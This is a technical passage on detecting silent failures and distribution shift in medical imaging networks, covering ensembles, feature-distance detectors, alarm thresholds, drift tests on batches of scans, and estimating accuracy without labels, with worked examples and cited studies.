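Low uncertainty also doesn't mean that an error is mild. In the same work's disease-grading test, the network graded one grade 3 case as grade 0, with a model uncertainty of 0.024. It graded another grade 3 case as grade 2, a much smaller mistake, with a model uncertainty of 0.027.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

The networks in an ensemble usually share their training data and design. In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) point out that these networks can therefore fail together on unfamiliar images.

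Suppose a tissue property equals the MRI signal x up to x = 2 and stays at 2 for stronger signals. All the training patients have signals below 2. Several networks, each trained on a different sample of n patients, fit a straight line through zero. If the noise in the training answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the squared signals average 1, the slopes of the lines have a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. For a new patient with a signal of 5, the correct value is 2, but the networks' estimates average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

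| Training patients | Spread between networks | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 3 |

With a hundred times more data of the same kind, the disagreement would be ten times smaller, but the error would stay the same. Real networks are more flexible than a straight line and would probably disagree more, but more data can have the same effect on them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the last layer of a network to distinguish photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of last layers that would fit the data. As they added training photographs, the range narrowed and the model uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was about as poor as a single network's uncertainty.

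### Information that the network discards

A network first turns an image x into a list of features, z(x), and computes everything else from that list. Two images with the same features get the same estimate and uncertainty, however different they look to a person.

Suppose a network is trained to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays of adults. It rescales every image to the same size and learns what share of the chest the heart should fill. A healthy infant's heart fills a larger share than an adult's. If the network has no feature that distinguishes an infant's chest from an adult's, it will classify the infant's heart as enlarged and may predict low uncertainty.

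*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) explains why networks lose such features. If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another. The paper proves that an idealised form of training, which keeps only what the task needs, removes this information completely. Real networks usually keep some of it.

A network can classify familiar images accurately and still fail to distinguish unfamiliar ones from them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified new photographs of them with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, which it had not been trained on, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A detector based on the features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

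### Shortcuts that raise confidence

A shortcut is a feature that appears alongside an answer in the training data but isn't evidence for it in general. Suppose an emergency ward, where most patients have pneumonia, prints a marker in the corner of its chest X-rays. A network trained on those images may learn to add 4 to its pneumonia score whenever the marker is present.

Suppose a healthy patient comes to the ward. The lungs alone give a score of −1, or a 27% probability of pneumonia. The marker raises the score to 3 and the probability to 95%. The entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.28 bits, so the network becomes more confident as its answer becomes wrong. Every network in an ensemble could learn the same shortcut.

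Predicted uncertainty can also stay low when an image contains an object that was never in the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which unfamiliar objects in medical images led to predictions as confident as those for ordinary images. If an object resembles the evidence for one diagnosis, a score based on confidence is unlikely to flag it.

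### Familiar images that need a different answer

Sometimes the images look like the training images and only the correct probability has changed. Suppose half the patients in the training data had a disease, and the network correctly gives a certain image a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. A screening clinic then uses the network on people of whom 1% have the disease. If the disease looks the same there, the correct odds for that image are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%.

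The network still predicts a probability of 90% because the image is the same. The entropy of its prediction is 0.47 bits and the correct entropy would be 0.41 bits, so the uncertainty is almost right even though the opposite diagnosis is more likely.

Uncertainty can also stay low when a change in labelling rules makes the answer wrong. For example, a network measures a lesion as 9 mm, with a σ of 0.5 mm. The chance that the lesion is severe is about 98% if the hospital calls lesions severe from 8 mm, but about 2% if it raises the limit to 10 mm. Neither the measurement nor its uncertainty should change, so the hospital has to detect the rule change from its own records.

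### What silent failures do to selective prediction

Suppose a network answers the 80 most confident of 100 scans and sends the other 20 to a doctor. At its original hospital, its predictions are wrong for 10 scans, and 8 of those go to the doctor, so 97.5% of its 80 answers are right. At a new hospital, its predictions are wrong for 30 scans, but still only 8 of those go to the doctor, so the accuracy of its answers falls to 72.5%. If its uncertainty had ranked the scans perfectly, 20 of the 30 would have gone to the doctor and the accuracy would have been 87.5%.

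*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) calls the difference between actual and ideal accuracy the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap is 2.5 percentage points at the original hospital and 15 at the new one. Rabanser traces it to five sources of error. The thesis also shows that someone could manipulate a network's uncertainty to hide errors while keeping its accuracy high.

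### The dispute over classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of method. A classifier's probabilities measure label uncertainty, the doubt about which of the diagnoses in its training data is right. They don't measure whether the image is out-of-distribution, and training only on familiar classes doesn't require the classifier to learn that distinction.

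A network's uncertainty about the label does not reliably show whether a scan is unlike its training data. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs. It may be highly uncertain about an ordinary scan that contains a faint shadow. If the training data included no tumours, it may also confidently diagnose a tumour as pneumonia because the two look similar enough.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well uncertainty separates familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. When familiar photographs showed several objects, so that more than one label was correct, uncertainty separated them from photographs of unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on label uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

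They then examined the usual remedies.

- Developers can train a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images. This improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%. A hospital might therefore get better warnings and worse answers on a new scanner.
- Developers can add a class for "anything else". It worked only for images that resembled the training examples of that class.
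- A separate model can estimate how probable each image is under the training distribution. An improbable image is not necessarily from a new distribution, though, and a probable one may be.

Their example for the last point uses one number per image. The number follows a bell curve with an average of 0 on the old scanner and 2 on the new one, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the old scanner's images assigns −3 and 3 the same low probability, although −3 is much more likely to come from the old scanner. Flagging improbable images gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging high numbers gives 0.92. Flagging high numbers requires knowing in advance that the new scanner's numbers will be higher.

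Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows that some reported failures occur simply because the network had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class. In a test on scanned documents, a detector correctly treated such a class as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran retrained the network without that class, the AUROC was 0.911.

Even after such tests were corrected, the detectors could not isolate the information in the network's responses that distinguished an unfamiliar class. In 19 clean settings, a simple classifier given labelled examples of that class could recognise it from those responses with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples did as well.

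Li, Lu and colleagues also question whether developers should flag every changed image. For noisy images or images from another hospital, they would often prefer a network that still works to one that raises an alarm. Anthony and colleagues give a reason to want the alarm as well. Their skin cancer classifier lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on photographs with purple ink marks and 9 points on those with black ones. *TrustLoRA* (2025) proposes rejecting wrong answers whatever their cause, and accepting right ones even if the image has changed. This is closer to what a doctor needs, but it is difficult because altered images of known classes can look like images of new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes also identifying the kind of change, since a hospital might denoise one image and discard another.

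Li, Lu and colleagues give a convincing reason not to expect label uncertainty to rise on every unfamiliar input. Their argument fits the fetal ultrasound result, in which networks trained to recognise scanners detected changes in image quality better than networks trained on the clinical task. But their experiments used photographs and text, and label uncertainty can still rise on unfamiliar scans, as it did when the prostate network was given a new MRI sequence. A hospital can use a rise in uncertainty as a warning if it has tested that warning on the kind of change it expects.

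### Changes that a reconstruction cannot reveal

Networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements fill the gaps with structures typical of the training images, so a patient with unusual anatomy may get a realistic but incorrect image without any warning.

Kim and Fridovich-Keil tested a way to detect this problem in simulated CT. They trained a network on handwritten zeros only, then used it to reconstruct all ten digits from X-ray views at 11, 22 or 33 random angles. They repeated each reconstruction with ten different sets of angles and measured how much the results varied. Both the variation and the errors were larger for the unfamiliar digits. The difference was clearest with 11 views, where the reconstruction depended most on the training images.

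They name two cases in which the method could mislead. A familiar image with more noise than the training data could trigger a false alarm. And if the unfamiliar part of an image doesn't affect the measurements, the method cannot detect it. Suppose a scanner records only the sum of each row and each column in these images of four pixels:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
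| Bottom row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Every row and column adds up to 1 in both image A and image B. If the training data contained only images like A, the network could reconstruct A for a patient whose true image is B, and repeating the reconstruction would give A again. A view along the diagonal would reveal the difference. CT uses many more views, but if there are too few, some differences still don't show up. The digit images in the experiment were only 28 × 28 pixels, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how well it would work on patients.

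### Distance from the training data

A detector can ignore the network's confidence and measure how far a scan's features are from those of the training scans. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average list of features in the training data, and Σ is a matrix describing how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A scan with values of 2 and 2 has D = 4.2, because bright scans usually have high contrast too. A scan with values of 2 and −2 is equally far from the average in a straight line, but its D is 80.

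González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, added this distance measure to a network already trained on 160 CT scans of patients with COVID-19 to outline lung damage. They took features from the middle of the network, averaged the distances over each scan, and set the threshold so that 95% of the training scans fell below it. The table compares the distance with ten runs of dropout and with the spread in predictions across mirrored copies of the scan.

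| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC, distance | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, mirrored copies | Missed by distance | Missed by dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other collections | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 4% | 79% |
| Test scans with added artefacts | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 45% | 100% |
| New hospital, COVID-19 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 14% | 58% |
| New hospital, other conditions | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 18% | 90% |

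The distance flagged many scans that dropout missed. It was weakest on artefacts such as blur, noise and ghost images. Dropout did much worse than chance on these because its uncertainty was usually lower on the degraded scans than on the originals.

Distance does not reliably identify wrong answers. It flagged some unfamiliar scans that the network outlined well, and it missed familiar-looking scans in which the lesions were too small or unusual for the network to outline well. At the new hospital, the network performed significantly worse on patients without COVID-19, but distance did not distinguish them from patients with the disease.

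The choice of features is critical. Features from the network's last layers gave an AUROC of only 0.50, no better than chance. With a different network design, one layer ranked scans well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but the reported error rates imply that the threshold would have flagged more than 90% of familiar test scans, making it useless.

Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detection methods on networks trained to classify skin lesions in photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested on photographs that had them. Most methods were worse at detecting these objects when their colour differed from that of the lesions. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. On average, changing from similar to dissimilar colours lowered the AUROC by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and by 1.5 points for confidence-based methods,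 which included dropout and ensembles.

The formula for D suggests why. A change of 3 in a feature with a variance of 9 adds only 3²/9 = 1 to the distance, while the same change in a feature with a variance of 0.25 adds 36. Colour tended to affect features that already varied widely in the training data, so even a striking colour could add little to it. Removing five combinations of features that were sensitive to colour narrowed the difference between red and black ink, but varying the colours during training did not do so reliably.

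The effect also appeared on chest X-rays. In a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, which look bright, a bright square was easier to detect than a dark one. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

### Appearance, noise and scanner settings

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because its training doesn't involve the clinical task, it may keep information that a diagnostic network discards.

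Jin, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models*, used one to check networks that outline parts of the heart on CT for radiotherapy. For each scan they computed four numbers:

- Appearance is the average similarity between the autoencoder's 256 numbers for this scan and those for ordinary scans.
- Intensity is the average brightness of the heart, minus the average for ordinary scans. It can reveal an injection of contrast agent.
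- Noise is the average squared difference between the scan and a smoothed copy of it.
- Shape is the overlap between the network's outline and a version rebuilt by another autoencoder, which had trained only on experts' outlines.

They then fitted a formula to predict the Dice index from these numbers, using 120 patients with experts' outlines. On 61 other patients, its average error was 0.041 across 19 outlining networks. The method therefore estimates how good an outline is, which a distance from the training data does not do directly.

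Each measure can miss some errors. Blur makes a scan smoother, so the noise measure could fall while the image gets worse. A wrong outline with a normal heart shape could pass the shape check. Jin and colleagues also cropped the scans around the experts' outlines, which a hospital would not have for a new patient, so performance in routine use might be worse. The formula can also go wrong on kinds of failure that did not occur in the 120 patients.

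Scanner settings are easier to check, because a program can compare the settings in a scan's file header with those in the training data. The MRI sequence that biased the myelin estimates was not in the training data, so this check could detect it even though the estimates varied little. The check doesn't use the network's features, so it works even if the network has discarded the relevant ones.

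But a changed setting may be harmless. Jin and colleagues reconstructed the scans of 20 patients with different fields of view, slice thicknesses and sharpness filters, and none significantly affected the outlines. Artificial noise did, lowering the Dice index by 0.07 to 0.41 for 18 of the 19 networks. Flagging every new setting would therefore have produced unnecessary alarms. Headers also don't record unusual anatomy or, as Anthony and colleagues note, ink marks on the skin.

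### Swapping image statistics

Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, test directly whether an answer depends on the look of the scan. Their network outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI. Inside the network, each feature forms a map F with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. These statistics partly reflect the scanner and settings. The test replaces them with the statistics μ′ and σ′ of a training scan:

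F′ = σ′ (F − μ) / σ + μ′

For example, a map with the values 2, 4 and 6 might become 6, 10 and 14, which keeps the pattern but changes the level and contrast. The network then draws the outline again. Le and colleagues repeat this with four training scans and use one minus the average Dice index between the new outlines and the original as the warning score. A large score means the outline changes when the image statistics do.

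The tests used two scan datasets, BraTS and UTSW. The worst fifth of the outlines in each test counted as failures, and the table gives the AUROC for detecting them.

| Training and test scans | Entropy | Ensemble of three | Swapping | Swapping and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS, then BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.923 |
| BraTS, then UTSW | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.895 |
| UTSW, then BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.826 |
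| UTSW, then UTSW | 0.905 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.920 |

Swapping did better than entropy in both tests on the other collection and about as well as the ensemble, using one trained network where the ensemble uses three. Combining it with entropy gave the best average, 0.891. If doctors reviewed the 20% of scans with the highest combined scores, they would see 67% of the failures, compared with 56% if they chose scans by entropy alone.

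The differences between the best methods are small, and some tests included few patients. When the network was trained on UTSW and tested on BraTS, the 95% interval for swapping ran from 0.71 to 0.94. Le and colleagues also chose the combination using the same data they evaluated it on, so it needs testing on other data.

A stable outline can still be wrong. If the network finds no tumour in the original scan or after any swap, the method counts the empty outlines as perfect agreement and gives an uncertainty score of zero. The replacement statistics come only from training scans, so the test covers a limited range of appearances. The statistics also contain information about the disease, including the tumour's grade, so a change in the outline may not be due to the scanner.

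Le and colleagues tried training the network to give the same outline after a swap. This did not consistently improve the outlines, and it made the warning less effective. A network that is less sensitive to a scan's appearance may give fewer signs that it has changed.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images and sometimes text, and adapt it to a particular task with fewer labelled scans. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that its developers trained on 11,467 CT scans and then adapted to classify lesions, assess lung nodules and predict survival from lung cancer.

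Training a model on many kinds of image could reduce the loss of information, because such training favours keeping the features that distinguish them. *Domain Feature Collapse* recommends using a pretrained model to filter out images from other domains before a specialised network analyses them.

In experiments on photographs, Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models with more training data generally detected unfamiliar images better. But even with features from a very large model, a classifier that had examples of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation. The usual detectors, which have no such examples, did worse.

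A detector that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on a harder one. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 detectors on photographs and sets every threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. One large model wrongly accepted an average of 21.2% of unfamiliar images on other benchmarks and 65.0% on the new one. Distance measures were the best or close to the best for every model, but every combination of model and detector accepted at least 64.4% of the new benchmark's unfamiliar images.

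Higher accuracy doesn't ensure better warnings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 networks of the same design, trained in different ways. Their accuracy on familiar photographs didn't reliably predict how well 21 methods could detect unfamiliar ones.

There is less evidence for medical images, and fair tests are hard to arrange. Anthony and colleagues left foundation models out of their comparison because the models had probably trained on the same public images or similar ones. Jiao and colleagues write that medical detection models still have difficulty with differences between patients and shifts in the data. A foundation model also cannot infer from one scan that a disease has become rarer or that a hospital has changed its grading rules.

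## Setting alarm thresholds and monitoring many scans

An uncertainty map of a brain scan can contain more than a million values, but a hospital needs a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. A program has to combine the values into one score and compare it with a threshold. Even a well-chosen threshold will miss changes that are small in each scan but affect all of them, such as a slight offset from a new scanner. A hospital can detect these changes only by looking at many scans together.

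### From a map to one score

The simplest score is the average uncertainty over all voxels, but large lesions raise it because they have more edge. Suppose one patient has a spherical lesion with a radius of 10 mm and another has one with a radius of 2 mm. If the edge voxels are equally uncertain in both, the first patient's average is about 25 times as high. But if the true edge is 0.5 mm inside the network's outline in both, the true lesion fills 86% of the large outline and only 42% of the small one, so the patient with the better outline has the much higher average.

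In *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2024) found this effect in MRI scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. They trained ensembles of five networks on 33 scans and tested them on 294 others. In the two test sets from other hospitals, the average entropy over the brain had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.61 with the Dice index, so patients with higher uncertainty tended to have better lesion outlines. Flagging patients with high average entropy would have been worse at finding poor outlines than picking patients at random. They explain that the networks do better on patients with a lot of lesion tissue, who also have the most lesion edge.

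Their alternative compares whole outlines instead of voxels:

U = 1 − (1/M) Σ IoU(S, S_m)

S is the ensemble's outline of all the lesions, S_m is the outline from network m, and M is the number of networks. IoU is the volume inside both outlines divided by the volume inside either. The uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.73 to −0.90 with the Dice index in the separate test sets, so a high score indicated a poor outline. When Molchanova and colleagues pooled the three test sets, the correlation weakened to −0.59 for one network design and −0.68 for the other. The same score can therefore correspond to different outline quality at different hospitals, and a threshold set at one may not suit another.

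Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared methods of pooling in ten tests of out-of-distribution detection. The images included lung CT and microscope slides, but also street scenes and crops. The plain average was close to guessing in six of the ten tests. It did very well when the unfamiliar lung nodules were more malignant, partly because those nodules were larger. The usual alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

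- A program can average only the pixels above a fixed uncertainty. This score can fall when uncertainty rises. With a cut-off of 0.5, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.9, but if the second rises to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75.
- It can average the most uncertain 5% of pixels. The result then depends on how much background the image contains. If 20 of 1,000 pixels have an uncertainty of 0.8 and the rest 0.1, the score is 0.38. Cropping the image to 400 pixels without losing any of the 20 raises it to 0.8.
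- It can average the pixels that the network assigned to an organ or lesion. This avoids the problem with the background, but a scan in which the network outlines nothing has no such pixels and needs a separate rule.

Averaging uncertainty over the outlined structures was among the best ways to detect unfamiliar images. The best method for finding bad outlines averaged the N most uncertain pixels, where N is the number of pixels the network had assigned to the structures. The fixed cut-off ranked last for unfamiliar images but did well at finding bad outlines, so developers should choose a pooling method based on the failure they want to detect.

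Guarino and colleagues also combined several scores. They computed every score for a set of familiar images, modelled which combinations of scores were common, and flagged images with improbable combinations. Overall, this was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images, but it did poorly on tissue slides from a new medical centre, where some of the individual scores worked. It also needs a large, representative set of familiar images.

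### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a hospital needs reference scans that resemble its usual scans and were not used to train the network. A threshold set on training scans can flag far too many new ones, as happened with one of the networks González and colleagues tested.

A common rule sets the alarm threshold at the mean of the reference scores plus two standard deviations. If the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.30. About 2.3% of ordinary scans will exceed it if the scores follow a bell curve. But uncertainty scores often have a long tail of high values, and the share can then be about 5%.

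Setting the threshold at a percentile controls the false alarm rate more directly. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a network that classified Mexican COVID-19 records in quarterly batches. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the uncertainties estimated with dropout in each training period. Performance on the cases below the threshold was almost constant over time, and most of the errors were in the flagged cases. These were patient records, so the result may not hold for images.

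Small reference sets give imprecise percentiles. If a hospital sets the threshold to flag 5 of 100 reference scans, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If it flags 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 20 of a hospital's next 1,000 scans are out-of-distribution, and a flag catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its alarms are correct. That share depends strongly on how common out-of-distribution scans are, even if the flag's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

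| Out-of-distribution scans in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scans. If it lowers the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 70%, there are 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, and 6 of the 20 unfamiliar scans go unnoticed instead of 2.

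A test of a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT shows that base rates also affect alarms about wrong answers. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) could not see inside the program, so they trained five networks on the same task and counted how many agreed with it. The table covers 2,919 CT studies.

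| Agreement with the commercial program | Program right | Program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, but the answer was still correct in about two-thirds of the cases with any disagreement. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds, flagging a positive answer if at most two of the five networks agreed with it and a negative answer only if none did.

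They then calculated the results for different shares of patients with bleeding. When 5% of patients had bleeding, which is typical of their outpatients, flagging positive answers could improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. The program's negative answers were already 98% accurate, so flagging those could improve accuracy by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. When 30% of patients had bleeding, which is typical of emergency patients, flagging negative answers could improve accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. A hospital might therefore use different thresholds in its emergency department and its outpatient clinic.

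All five networks agreed with a wrong answer in only about 4% of cases, but these cases made up 23% of the program's errors. Most involved very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers automated risk decisions in general, notes that comparing models also cannot detect a change over time that affects all of them identically. But harmless changes cause fewer false alarms with this method, because the models continue to agree.

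### Small changes that only many scans reveal

Suppose a new scanner adds 0.05 to every measurement of a tissue property. Ordinary measurements vary between scans with a standard deviation of 0.112, so the offset moves a single scan by only 0.45 standard deviations. An alarm for measurements more than two standard deviations from the average would flag 6.7% of scans from the new scanner, compared with 4.6% of ordinary scans.

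Averaging makes the offset visible because random differences between scans partly cancel out while the offset remains. The standard error of the average, which is its typical random error, is 0.112/√n for n independent scans.

| Scans in the average | Standard error | Offset in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.45 |
| 25 independent scans | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 100 independent scans | 0.011 | 4.5 |
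| 100 scans, five each of 20 patients | 0.023 | 2.2 |

Repeated scans of the same patients add little because they do not average out the differences between patients. The last row uses the standard deviations assumed in the earlier example of bias, 0.10 for the true values and 0.05 for the noise.

The network in that example keeps 80% of each measurement's deviation from the average, so its estimates rise by 0.04. Its predicted uncertainty stays at 0.045 for every scan, although the typical error grows to 0.060. A monitor that tracked only the uncertainty would never detect the new scanner, however many scans it averaged. The monitor also has to track the network's input measurements and its estimates.

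A hospital can monitor scans as they arrive, without waiting for a full batch, by using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to add up small deviations. For each scan, the program calculates how many standard deviations the measurement is above the usual average, subtracts 0.22, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. If the alarm threshold is 10, the new scanner triggers the alarm after about 40 scans on average. Without any offset, false alarms occur about once in 1,400 scans. A second total can detect measurements that are too low. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions earlier work that used such charts to track the inputs of medical AI.

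*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that uses 48 facts about each patient, rather than images, to predict the risk of a hospital stay. Monitoring these inputs detected a real shift in the results of one blood test, LDH. Clalit then reran the model on past data with and without a correction to see how the shift affected its predictions.

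### Tests on batches of scans

An average can stay the same while other features of the data change, so researchers often compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number per scan, such as the network's probability of disease. Suppose 80% of the reference scans have a probability below 0.3, but only 65% of the new ones do. The gap at 0.3 is then 0.15. The test finds the largest such gap at any value and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. With 2,000 reference scans, the gap must be about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level for a batch of 100 new scans, and about 0.05 for a batch of 1,000.

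To compare new images with a reference set, a program can turn each image into a list of numerical features and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD adds the average similarity between pairs of reference images to the average similarity between pairs of new images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between reference and new images. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To find out how large the MMD could be by chance, the program mixes the two sets, divides them at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time.

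Roschewitz and colleagues compared these tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and found that the better test depended on what had changed. When the mix of scanners changed in batches of 250 mammography exams, tests on the network's outputs detected 25% of the changes. Tests on image features detected at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. On chest X-rays, output tests detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. When the disease became more or less common, however, output tests did much better, and feature tests detected fewer than half of the changes on average.

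The best features for detecting changes in the images came from networks trained without diagnostic labels. Even a network trained this way on everyday photographs worked well. A network trained to make diagnoses may have discarded information about the scanner.

Using both kinds of test, with a stricter significance level to allow for the extra tests, detected nearly every type of change more than 80% of the time in batches of 1,000. False alarms occurred in about 5% of unchanged batches, and somewhat more often for mammograms. At the 5% rate, a hospital that tested a new batch every day would have about 18 false alarms a year.

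Other studies rank the tests differently, probably because they looked at different changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19, and also artificially changed the mix of patients, for example by age or sex. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, tests on the network's outputs were almost as sensitive in this study as tests that combined outputs with image features. Many of these changes affected how common the diseases were, which output tests detect well. Kore and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the number of scans, and that measuring a network's performance was not a good substitute for testing the data.

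Dombrowski and colleagues describe a third approach, which is to train a classifier to distinguish new scans from reference scans. If the classifier does better than chance on scans it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ. This approach worked best in a study of retinal photographs from several hospitals, but it requires training another classifier for each comparison.

### A new scanner or different patients

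A rise in the average measurement could mean that either the scanner or the patients have changed. If new patients' true values were 0.05 higher, the measurements would rise exactly as they did with the faulty offset. Higher estimates would be correct for these patients, though the network's estimates would rise by only 0.04.

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that separates a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images:

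1. Use the network's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new batch.
2. Select reference scans again so that the disease is equally common in both sets.
3. Compare the image features. If the difference has gone, attribute the change to the disease becoming more or less common.
4. If a difference remains, the images have changed as well. Compare the outputs before and after the adjustment to see whether the disease has also become more or less common.

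Suppose 10% of the reference patients and 30% of the new ones have pneumonia. After the adjustment, 30% of each group has it. If the new X-rays still look different, the higher rate of pneumonia alone cannot explain the difference.

With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency on average. It identified 89% of scanner or site changes with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. When both kinds of change happened together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. A hospital that examines 20 patients a day would need about 50 days to collect 1,000 images.

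The procedure cannot tell whether a change comes from a new scanner or a different patient population. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information such as the patients' ages and sexes. The scanner model and settings in the file headers can also help. If measurements rise only on the new scanner, and the hospital assigns patients to its scanners at random, the scanner is the likely cause. Scanning a phantom or a few volunteers on both machines would be a more direct test.

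Dombrowski and colleagues describe a system that combines file headers, image features and the network's outputs. In simulations with chest X-rays, its developers added side-view images, scans of children, and cases the network was uncertain about. Changes in the combined measure were useful signs that performance might be falling.

A group of hospitals should also look at each site separately. Suppose five hospitals each scan 100 patients and only one has the scanner that adds 0.05. The average over all 500 scans rises by 0.01, which is 2 standard errors, but the affected hospital's average is 4.5 standard errors too high. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes such a system for a network that predicts how breast tumours will respond to chemotherapy. A separate program monitors the network's outputs at each site, and the system combines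 the results. So far it has been tested in a simulation with real images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A detected change may be harmless. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines what a hospital should conclude when signals disagree. It would be most useful to know the network's accuracy after the change, but the hospital may have to estimate this without true diagnoses.

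Several methods estimate a network's accuracy from its average confidence, which would equal its accuracy if the network were well calibrated. Most networks are overconfident. For example, a network might have an average confidence of 90% on labelled reference scans but an accuracy of 84%. The methods therefore use such scans to correct for overconfidence first.

- Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant so that the average confidence becomes 84%.
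- Difference of confidences subtracts the gap of six percentage points. If the average confidence at a new hospital is 82%, the estimated accuracy is 76%.
- Average thresholded confidence finds the level that 84% of the reference scans exceed. If only 71% of the new scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 71%.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improved these methods by fitting a separate correction for each diagnosis or tissue type, because a single correction can leave a network overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They then averaged the results of three methods, choosing a different combination for each task and measure. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

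| Task | Measure | Best earlier method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions and everyday objects | Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Classifying skin lesions and everyday objects | Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Outlining the heart on MRI | Dice index | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Outlining the prostate or brain lesions on MRI | Dice index | 16.1 | 7.7 |

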